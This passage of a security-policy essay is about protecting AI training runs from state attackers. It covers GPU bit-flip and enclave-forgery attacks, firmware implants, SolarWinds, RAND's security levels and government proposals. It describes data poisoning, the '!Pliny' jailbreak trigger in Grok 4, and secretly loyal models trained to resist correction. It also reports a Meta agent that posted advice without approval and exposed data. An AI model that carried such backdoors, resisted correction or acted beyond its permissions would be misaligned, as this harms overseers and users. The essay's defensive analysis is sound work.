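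These attacks are a limited threat to the largest training runs, which mostly use data-centre GPUs with a different type of memory. The 2025 and 2026 studies both tested cards with that type of memory and flipped no bits on them. A laboratory that doesn't share its GPUs with strangers also has fewer potential attackers, though a junior employee or an AI agent with permission to run one job would have enough access. For vulnerable cards, the GPUThor paper recommends stronger error correction and memory that counts how often a program activates each row.

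During training, a weight that jumped from 0.01 to 655 would probably show up in the model's logged error.

### Ordinary faults as cover

It is much harder to tell whether someone caused the damage deliberately, because large clusters also suffer silent data corruption. Suppose a cluster averages one such error every ten days. Over 90 days, the laboratory should expect nine errors, or 12 if a saboteur adds three. But a cluster with no sabotage would have 12 or more about 20% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent, so the total alone wouldn't justify an investigation.

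The GPU's error records may not reveal an attack. When three bits flip in one block, error correction can change the block to the wrong value without warning. GPUThor also found that the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops. After nine uncorrectable errors in one section of memory, the GPU marks itself as faulty enough to return to the manufacturer. A technician who follows the normal procedure might therefore send back a GPU that holds evidence of an attack.

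The laboratory can test the suspect GPU by moving it to an isolated machine and running a calculation with a known result. A faulty chip will often fail again. If the errors stop, the laboratory should check which jobs ran on the GPU before each error and who had access to it.

### Stealing the keys that sign attestations

Forging an attestation takes more skill or access than crashing a GPU, but researchers have done it too. In October 2025, a team disclosed an attack on the enclaves of Intel and AMD servers. Their paper, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), describes a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. They built it for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

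The recordings are useful because the memory encryption produces the same result whenever the processor writes the same data to the same address, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The team attacked a fully updated Intel machine and extracted a key used to certify its attestations. They could then sign a report claiming that any program was running in an enclave. They also ran GPU work with no protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting one from a different computer.

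The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system kernel. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as taking three minutes, so a technician who opens a server for a routine repair would have enough time.

No update will fix this weakness. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its enclaves are not meant to protect against such physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces another 2025 attack, Battering RAM, to the same weakness. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued them, partly because they were slow. Chuang and colleagues add that the server versions also dropped the guarantee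 that nobody has altered the memory. For a training run, that guarantee may matter more than secrecy.

Some attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes one that extracts the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to use the chain of hashes. With the root seed, an attacker can sign as any firmware version, including versions that AMD releases later to fix the flaw. The attacker needs full control of the host and a way to rewrite its firmware. Shen and Qin rewrote it through the BMC. A cautious laboratory would stop relying on attestations from these processors. Shen and Qin haven't shown that the attack works on newer ones.

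Attackers have already broken into BMCs in practice. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software, that let attackers bypass the login remotely. It received the maximum severity score of 10. CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June, and Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes it as the first BMC flaw on the list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for applying the manufacturer's fix or, if there was none, no longer using the product. Nobody appears to have publicly combined this flaw with Shen and Qin's attack, but an intruder who controlled a BMC would already have one of the two things that attack requires. Laboratories should keep BMCs on a separate network that very few people can reach.

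A forged attestation lets someone who has altered the training program make the machine appear to be running the approved one. The forgery doesn't change the model by itself, but any scheme that runs its checks inside an enclave, as Liu and Sharma's witness program could, loses its evidence that the checks took place.

### Planting a chosen behaviour through firmware

Using firmware to give a model one particular hidden behaviour is the hardest aim, and there seems to be no public example of this. The closest evidence is earlier work, cited in *GPUHammer*, in which researchers planted backdoors in finished models by flipping chosen bits in ordinary computer memory. Those researchers had fixed weights to study, but during training the weights change at every step. Firmware with access only to large tables of numbers would have to work out which layer the numbers belong to and how to change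 them.

A single altered GPU also has limited influence. If 10,000 GPUs contribute equally to each gradient, one of them supplies 0.01% of the average. To shift the average by one unit, it would have to shift its own gradient by 10,000 units, which ordinary monitoring should detect. Someone who altered the firmware of every GPU could spread the same change across all of them.

Most attackers would probably find it easier to use firmware as a hidden way into the server and then change the data or training code like any other intruder. Intelligence services very likely have the skill for this. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes a spying group with two modules that could reprogram the firmware of more than a dozen brands of hard drive. The implant survived wiping and reformatting the disk. Costin Raiu, a researcher at Kaspersky, said writing it required the manufacturers' private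 source code (The Christian Science Monitor's *Did the NSA embed spyware in your computer?*).

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group*, the group had been active since 2001 and had infected about 500 systems in at least 42 countries. Many people believe it belonged to the NSA. The EFF, a digital rights organisation, notes that an anonymous former NSA employee told Reuters the agency had developed the software. The group's disk firmware implants were for spying and persistence, so they show that a well-resourced group can get into firmware and stay there, but not that it can steer a model's training. If such an implant returned altered training samples, hashing each sample after reading it would detect the change.

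### Checking the hardware

Comparing firmware hashes with an approved list will catch an amateur who installs an altered version. A GPU's attestation doesn't cover the BMC or network cards, so the laboratory should check those too. The comparison won't catch malicious firmware that the manufacturer signed. Since TEE.fail and Shen and Qin's attack, a matching hash is also weak evidence if an attacker may have stolen the machine's keys.

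Buying from several manufacturers means an attacker has to prepare several implants. This helps less than it might seem, since Equation's tools covered more than a dozen brands, and TEE.fail worked against enclaves that depend on Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. Mixed hardware is more useful when the laboratory uses one manufacturer's chips to check another's. It can audit the run as ReplayAudit does, but repeat the sampled steps on the other manufacturer's chips. That would very probably expose an implant that altered many steps.

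Both kinds of chip have to round identically for an exact comparison, and this requirement made OPEN-1B's training several times slower. Repeating the training steps on more GPUs of the same model costs less and would reveal a fault or an implant in one machine. But if every GPU of that model has the same malicious firmware, the firmware could make the same change in the repeat.

Since TEE.fail, attestation has depended on knowing where a machine is and who can open it. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only individually approved processors. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines. A laboratory that owns its data centre can keep its own list of approved processors, require two people for every repair, and photograph the inside of each server before closing it. A laboratory that rents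 machines has to rely on the cloud company to do this.

These precautions work best against an insider at the data centre. A technician who attaches a device to a memory slot also needs control of the operating system, can usually tamper with only a few machines, and leaves behind hardware that a colleague might find. Even if the technician forges an attestation, different staff at a second site can replay the training and find that the weights don't match.

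A state that works through a supplier can alter thousands of machines before the laboratory receives them. If it has recruited someone with access to the manufacturer's signing key, secure boot will accept the malicious firmware and attestation will report it as genuine. Locked doors and careful repairs don't help against this attack, and a second site that bought the same equipment may have the same implant. However, the state must write the firmware long before it knows what model the machines will train, so it will probably need to send instructions later. A laboratory can therefore make the attack harder by cutting its BMCs and training machines off from the internet.

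## What would it take to hold against a state?

In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service put a backdoor into Orion, SolarWinds software that many companies and government agencies used to manage their networks. The attackers did this without leaving the backdoor in the source code that SolarWinds developers worked on. The attack didn't involve AI, but investigators have documented unusually well how a state got into a production pipeline and stayed hidden there.

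### How the SolarWinds attack worked

GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's auditors, dates the break-in to as early as January 2019. SolarWinds had initially dated it to 4 September 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021). The intruders first tested whether they could insert code into Orion. A timeline from New York's financial regulator, summarised in the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*, dates this test to around September 2019 and the real backdoor to 20 February 2020.

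To insert the backdoor, the intruders installed a program on the server that turned Orion's source code into a finished product. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, a technical analysis by one of the firms that investigated, explains what the program did:

1. It checked every second whether the server was compiling anything.
2. If so, it read the compiler's memory to see whether the product was Orion.
3. It hashed one source file to make sure it was the version the intruders had prepared for, then replaced it with a copy that contained the backdoor.
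4. When the compiler finished, it put the original file back.

The intruders also turned off compiler warnings around their own code. They apparently built in a quiet way to stop the program, because killing it halfway through could have caused an error that a developer would investigate.

SolarWinds signed the finished product as usual and distributed it between March and June. Nearly 18,000 customers received it, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The security company FireEye detected an intrusion in its own systems in November and told SolarWinds about the backdoor on 12 December, almost ten months after the intruders inserted it.

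The intruders used the backdoor against only a small share of the customers who had it. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* gives SolarWinds' estimate of fewer than 100, or under 0.6%, and reports that nine federal agencies were among the victims. An intelligence service that poisoned a model might be similarly selective, using a trigger that only a few targets would ever encounter.

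### Which controls would have caught it?

Code review and two-person approval would not have helped, because nobody submitted a change for review. Checking the signature would not have exposed the tampering, because the signature was valid. Hashing the stored source code before and after the build would not have exposed it either, because the hashes would have matched.

The SolarWinds intruders' method would also work against a training run that checks only its stored data. Hashing each sample as it loads would expose a swapped data file, but intruders with as much control over the server could probably alter the hashing program too.

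A second build on a clean machine would have been a better check. SolarWinds' source code was sound, so the second build would have lacked the backdoor, and comparing the two would have revealed the tampering if the company's builds were reproducible enough. The equivalent for a training run is an exact repeat by a second team. But if the intruders had access by January 2019, they had about 13 months before inserting the backdoor, long enough to look for a second build server too.

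Security software on the build server might also have detected the intruders' program. CrowdStrike's *Stellar Performances* reports that, in a test run after the attack, a detection model the company had shipped in September 2019 flagged the program with high confidence. CrowdStrike sells this software. Intruders who knew that SolarWinds used the software could have tested their program against it first and changed whatever it flagged.

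### RAND's scale of attackers

SolarWinds' attackers had far more time and skill than most companies prepare for. RAND's report on protecting model weights (2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to steal weights, and sorts attackers into five categories by their resources. Each category has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, that a system must meet to withstand that kind of attacker.

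The first two levels cover amateurs and professionals looking for easy targets. Banerjee and Aarne describe the other three as follows:

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by many foreign intelligence services | About 100, for about a year | Up to $10 million |
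| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, over several years | Close to $1 billion |

SL3 covers a patient insider who acts alone. If an intelligence service recruits that person, SL3 is no longer enough, because specialists elsewhere can write the poisoned samples, study the filters and prepare a cover story.

Even the richest states can't run many of the largest cyber operations. RAND notes that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, so a single billion-dollar operation would have used more than a quarter of that. However, states reuse tools and access they have already paid for, and RAND warns that the extra cost of attacking one more target can be much lower than the cost of developing the attack.

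RAND's experts agreed fairly well about what amateurs and criminals could do, but much less about states, the strongest attackers. Many of the national security experts said that most of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public. Estimates of state capabilities based on publicly known attacks are therefore likely to be too low.

### Security built to stop theft

RAND's report acknowledges that integrity matters but covers only the theft of weights. It omits data poisoning from its list of attacks because poisoning is less likely to help someone steal a model. That is reasonable for a report about theft, but it means a laboratory could meet the SL5 benchmark and still have no good way to find poisoned data.

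The highest level calls for measures such as completely isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on how much data can leave them. These measures work well against theft partly because weights are large. RAND describes the leading models of 2024 as taking up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent.

Isolation helps less against tampering, because a laboratory still has to bring training data, software libraries, firmware updates and new machines into the network, and an attacker can hide something in any of them. RAND cites a rumour that GPT-4's training data came to more than 10 terabytes. A few hundred poisoned documents would be easy to miss in that much data. Isolation would still make it harder for an intruder to watch the training run, adjust the attack or send instructions to an implant.

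Later work on SL5 has mostly kept the focus on protecting secrets and facilities. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author of the RAND report, calls for a national effort to reach that level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* is also about disclosure. It applies the five-level approach to research ideas, which a person can give away in a short conversation, and lists 44 ways to obtain them.

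The SL5 Task Force, which develops security standards for AI companies, gives more practical detail in its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). The standard adapts a NIST catalogue of security controls to AI infrastructure and contains 43 controls in ten families. It is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan these years ahead.

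Many of these controls should make tampering harder. A guarded building protects a server from someone with a memory recorder as well as someone with a hard drive, and careful hiring may keep out a recruit who would alter a dataset. But neither can reveal whether a document collected from the web is poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend adding integrity protections to the existing levels instead of writing a separate standard, so that companies don't have to follow two sets of rules. That seems sensible, since both kinds of protection depend on the same logins, machines and people.

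### The case that companies need a government

Banerjee and Aarne argue that most AI companies lack the expertise to defend themselves against intelligence services. Even a company with good security engineers can't easily find out which of its employees a foreign service has approached, or which unknown software flaws that service is holding in reserve, though governments sometimes can. The SL5 Task Force has also identified requirements that companies may ultimately be unable to meet without government involvement.

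States also have many ways in. RAND's list of 38 attack methods ranges from stolen passwords and bribes to tampered equipment and armed break-ins. Eight of the methods were probably feasible only for the two strongest categories of attacker. CFR's *Scaling Intelligence* notes that defenders have to close every path because an attacker needs only one. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

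Some laboratories may still leave obvious routes open to attackers. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, although he expected companies to increasingly confine them to data centres.

Even government help does not guarantee security. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and the SolarWinds backdoor reached nine federal agencies. The evidence that a company acting alone would probably lose to a determined state is much stronger than the evidence that government help would make it safe.

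### The case that tampering favours the defender

A thief succeeds as soon as the weights leave the building. Someone who tampers with a model has to keep the change hidden for as long as they want to use it. They must get in, make the change, and then escape notice through the rest of training, through testing and through months of use. Suppose that defenders have a 20% chance of noticing something at each of these five stages:

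chance of staying hidden throughout = 0.8⁵ = 33%

A thief who only had to get through two such stages would succeed 64% of the time. These numbers are invented and real stages aren't independent, but the example shows why weak checks at several stages can add up to a fairly good defence against tampering.

The attacker also needs the change to work. Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) considers someone who gives a model a secret loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The remaining three months of training might remove it, so the attacker would also have to train the model to resist correction. Inserting the loyalty at the end of the run would avoid those three months, but companies keep updating their models after release, and these updates might remove it too. The SolarWinds attackers could run a trial and inspect the finished program, whereas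 someone who poisons a model can't be sure how the behaviour will generalise, and testing it may leave records.

Banerjee gives five reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than models that develop harmful aims on their own:

- Defenders may be able to copy the attacker's method, make a disloyal model themselves and learn what to look for.
- He expects attackers to use AI researchers to do the difficult work, so defenders can look for the human instructions in chat logs.
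- Different companies' models are unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so they can check each other's work.
- Catching an attacker once may prevent that person from trying again.
- There are few likely beneficiaries. He counts about 25 high-priority ones, or 500 to 2,000 people if defenders include all the technical insiders, and testers can check for loyalty to each.

This is a comparison with a different danger, and Banerjee doesn't claim that companies can already resist states. He expects several states to have secret insiders at leading AI companies by the time AI can do AI research by itself. He also calls the first advantage a weak claim, because an attack that defenders can learn to detect is possible but not necessarily likely.

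States can get around most of the other defenses. An intelligence service with its own capable model wouldn't have to type incriminating instructions into the victim's system. Data it poisons on the public web might affect several companies' models at once, which would make them less useful for checking one another. Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, which would leave it without an equal to check its model. The list of beneficiaries doesn't help against a backdoor that anyone with the password can use. A company also can't dismiss a foreign intelligence service the way it can an engineer.

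The last difference matters a great deal to the arithmetic. If each attempt has a 33% chance of staying hidden and getting caught costs the state nothing, three attempts give it a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.33)³ = 70%

Defending several stages works much better if a failed attempt makes the next one harder or too costly to try.

### Would a state take the risk?

Banerjee wants to deter attackers by making them expect detection often enough, and consequences serious enough, that they don't try. States do seem to care about detection. The SolarWinds intruders worked hard to avoid build errors and ignored almost all of the customers they could have attacked. But the risk of detection didn't stop them from attacking, and the United States has publicly blamed Russia for the attack.

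A state may also have easier ways to get what it wants. It could break directly into the few organisations it cares about, or bribe someone who works there. If it wants to slow a rival's AI research, it could introduce bugs into the training software without worrying about what the model learns. Banerjee and Aarne consider such sabotage quite plausible during an intense race between the United States and China.

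In past sabotage, states have sometimes chosen the more elaborate method anyway. Banerjee gives two examples in his earlier essay on integrity. The CIA's Operation Merlin passed flawed nuclear designs to Iran. Stuxnet, a computer worm that many people attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. He cautions that successful sabotage may never become public, so known cases are a poor guide to how often it happens.

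Public attempts to influence models look less impressive so far. Russia's Pravda network has published millions of articles on about 150 websites designed to attract AI crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had changed models through their training data. In a preliminary study he cites, 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and the few references to Pravda sites appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions with few reliable sources. The chatbots may have found the sites through web search rather than training.

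By contrast, one person seems to have given Grok 4 a backdoor by accident. Grok's training data included posts from X, where Pliny the Liberator had shared so many ways around AI models' safety rules that typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove Grok 4's restrictions. A consistent link between a trigger and a behaviour may therefore matter more than the volume of text, and an intelligence service could easily learn to write text with such a link.

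For a state that wants access to many targets at once, a model used by millions of programmers could be worth much more effort than any single target. The SolarWinds compromise offered the same advantage on a smaller scale. I think states are less likely to attack today's models because they have easier alternatives, but this will be less reassuring as companies and governments hand more of their work to a few models.

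### Four proposals for government

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to begin by staging attacks on AI companies that agree to be tested. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' infrastructure, while private specialists would assume that a break-in had succeeded and try to poison a model. The specialists would work on copies of the training systems, because poisoning a real training run could ruin it. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. From the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

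The model for this is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. It exposed weak defences and helped lead to what became US Cyber Command. A similar exercise could also replace some of the guesswork about detection rates with measurements, although Banerjee and Aarne would keep the detailed results classified.

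The second proposal is for NIST to write voluntary standards that cover both theft and tampering, starting with SL3. The third is a centre where AI companies, data centre operators and security agencies share warnings. Companies would need legal protection to exchange details of poisoning attacks, since competition law might otherwise discourage them. After SolarWinds, federal agencies told GAO that sharing information with each other had often been slow and difficult, and that some agencies had kept too little data for investigators to collect good evidence.

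Finally, they propose research programmes on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and safely using models that nobody fully trusts. They would hire three programme managers and open an office in the San Francisco Bay Area to recruit people who won't move to the East Coast.

None of the four appears to have been publicly adopted in the form they suggest. The White House's AI Action Plan already called for an information-sharing centre, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that it would serve critical industries that use AI, not the companies that develop it. The SL5 standard builds on NIST's catalogue, but NIST didn't write the standard.

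Legal duties also cover theft and access more fully than poisoned data. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised modification as well as transfer. Developers must report unauthorised modification of weights only if it results in death or injury, so one that found a backdoor before it hurt anyone might have nothing to report under that heading. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models bases its security commitment on the risks of unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Neither requires a developer to prove which data produced a model.

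### What it would cost

Banerjee and Aarne give no figures for how much their measures would reduce productivity. The cost of repeating a run exactly is the easiest to estimate, and doing so more than doubles the training bill.

The burden of isolation is harder to estimate. Researchers on an isolated network can't install a new library or look something up online without going through a checkpoint, and a model can't learn by browsing the web there at all. If these delays took up one working day in five, which is only a guess, a 12-month project would take 15 months. A three-month delay would worry any company with close competitors. RAND also notes that companies need to keep their models available to customers online, which limits how far they can isolate the systems that run them.

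Vetting takes time and reduces the number of people a company can hire. It also does nothing about AI agents, which can cause harm even when their operators have passed a background check. CFR reports that accounts belonging to software now substantially outnumber those belonging to people. It also describes an incident at Meta in March 2026, when an agent posted incorrect advice on an internal forum without its operator's approval. An employee followed the advice, which exposed sensitive data for nearly two hours.

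A laboratory can reduce this burden by isolating only the systems that turn approved data into released weights. Most researchers could then keep working with smaller models on ordinary networks, while a smaller, vetted group repeated successful experiments on the isolated systems. Even this arrangement needs a suitable building, separate machines and trained staff, which take years to put in place. A company that waits for evidence of a state attack before starting will have to keep training on its existing systems in the meantime or stop training.
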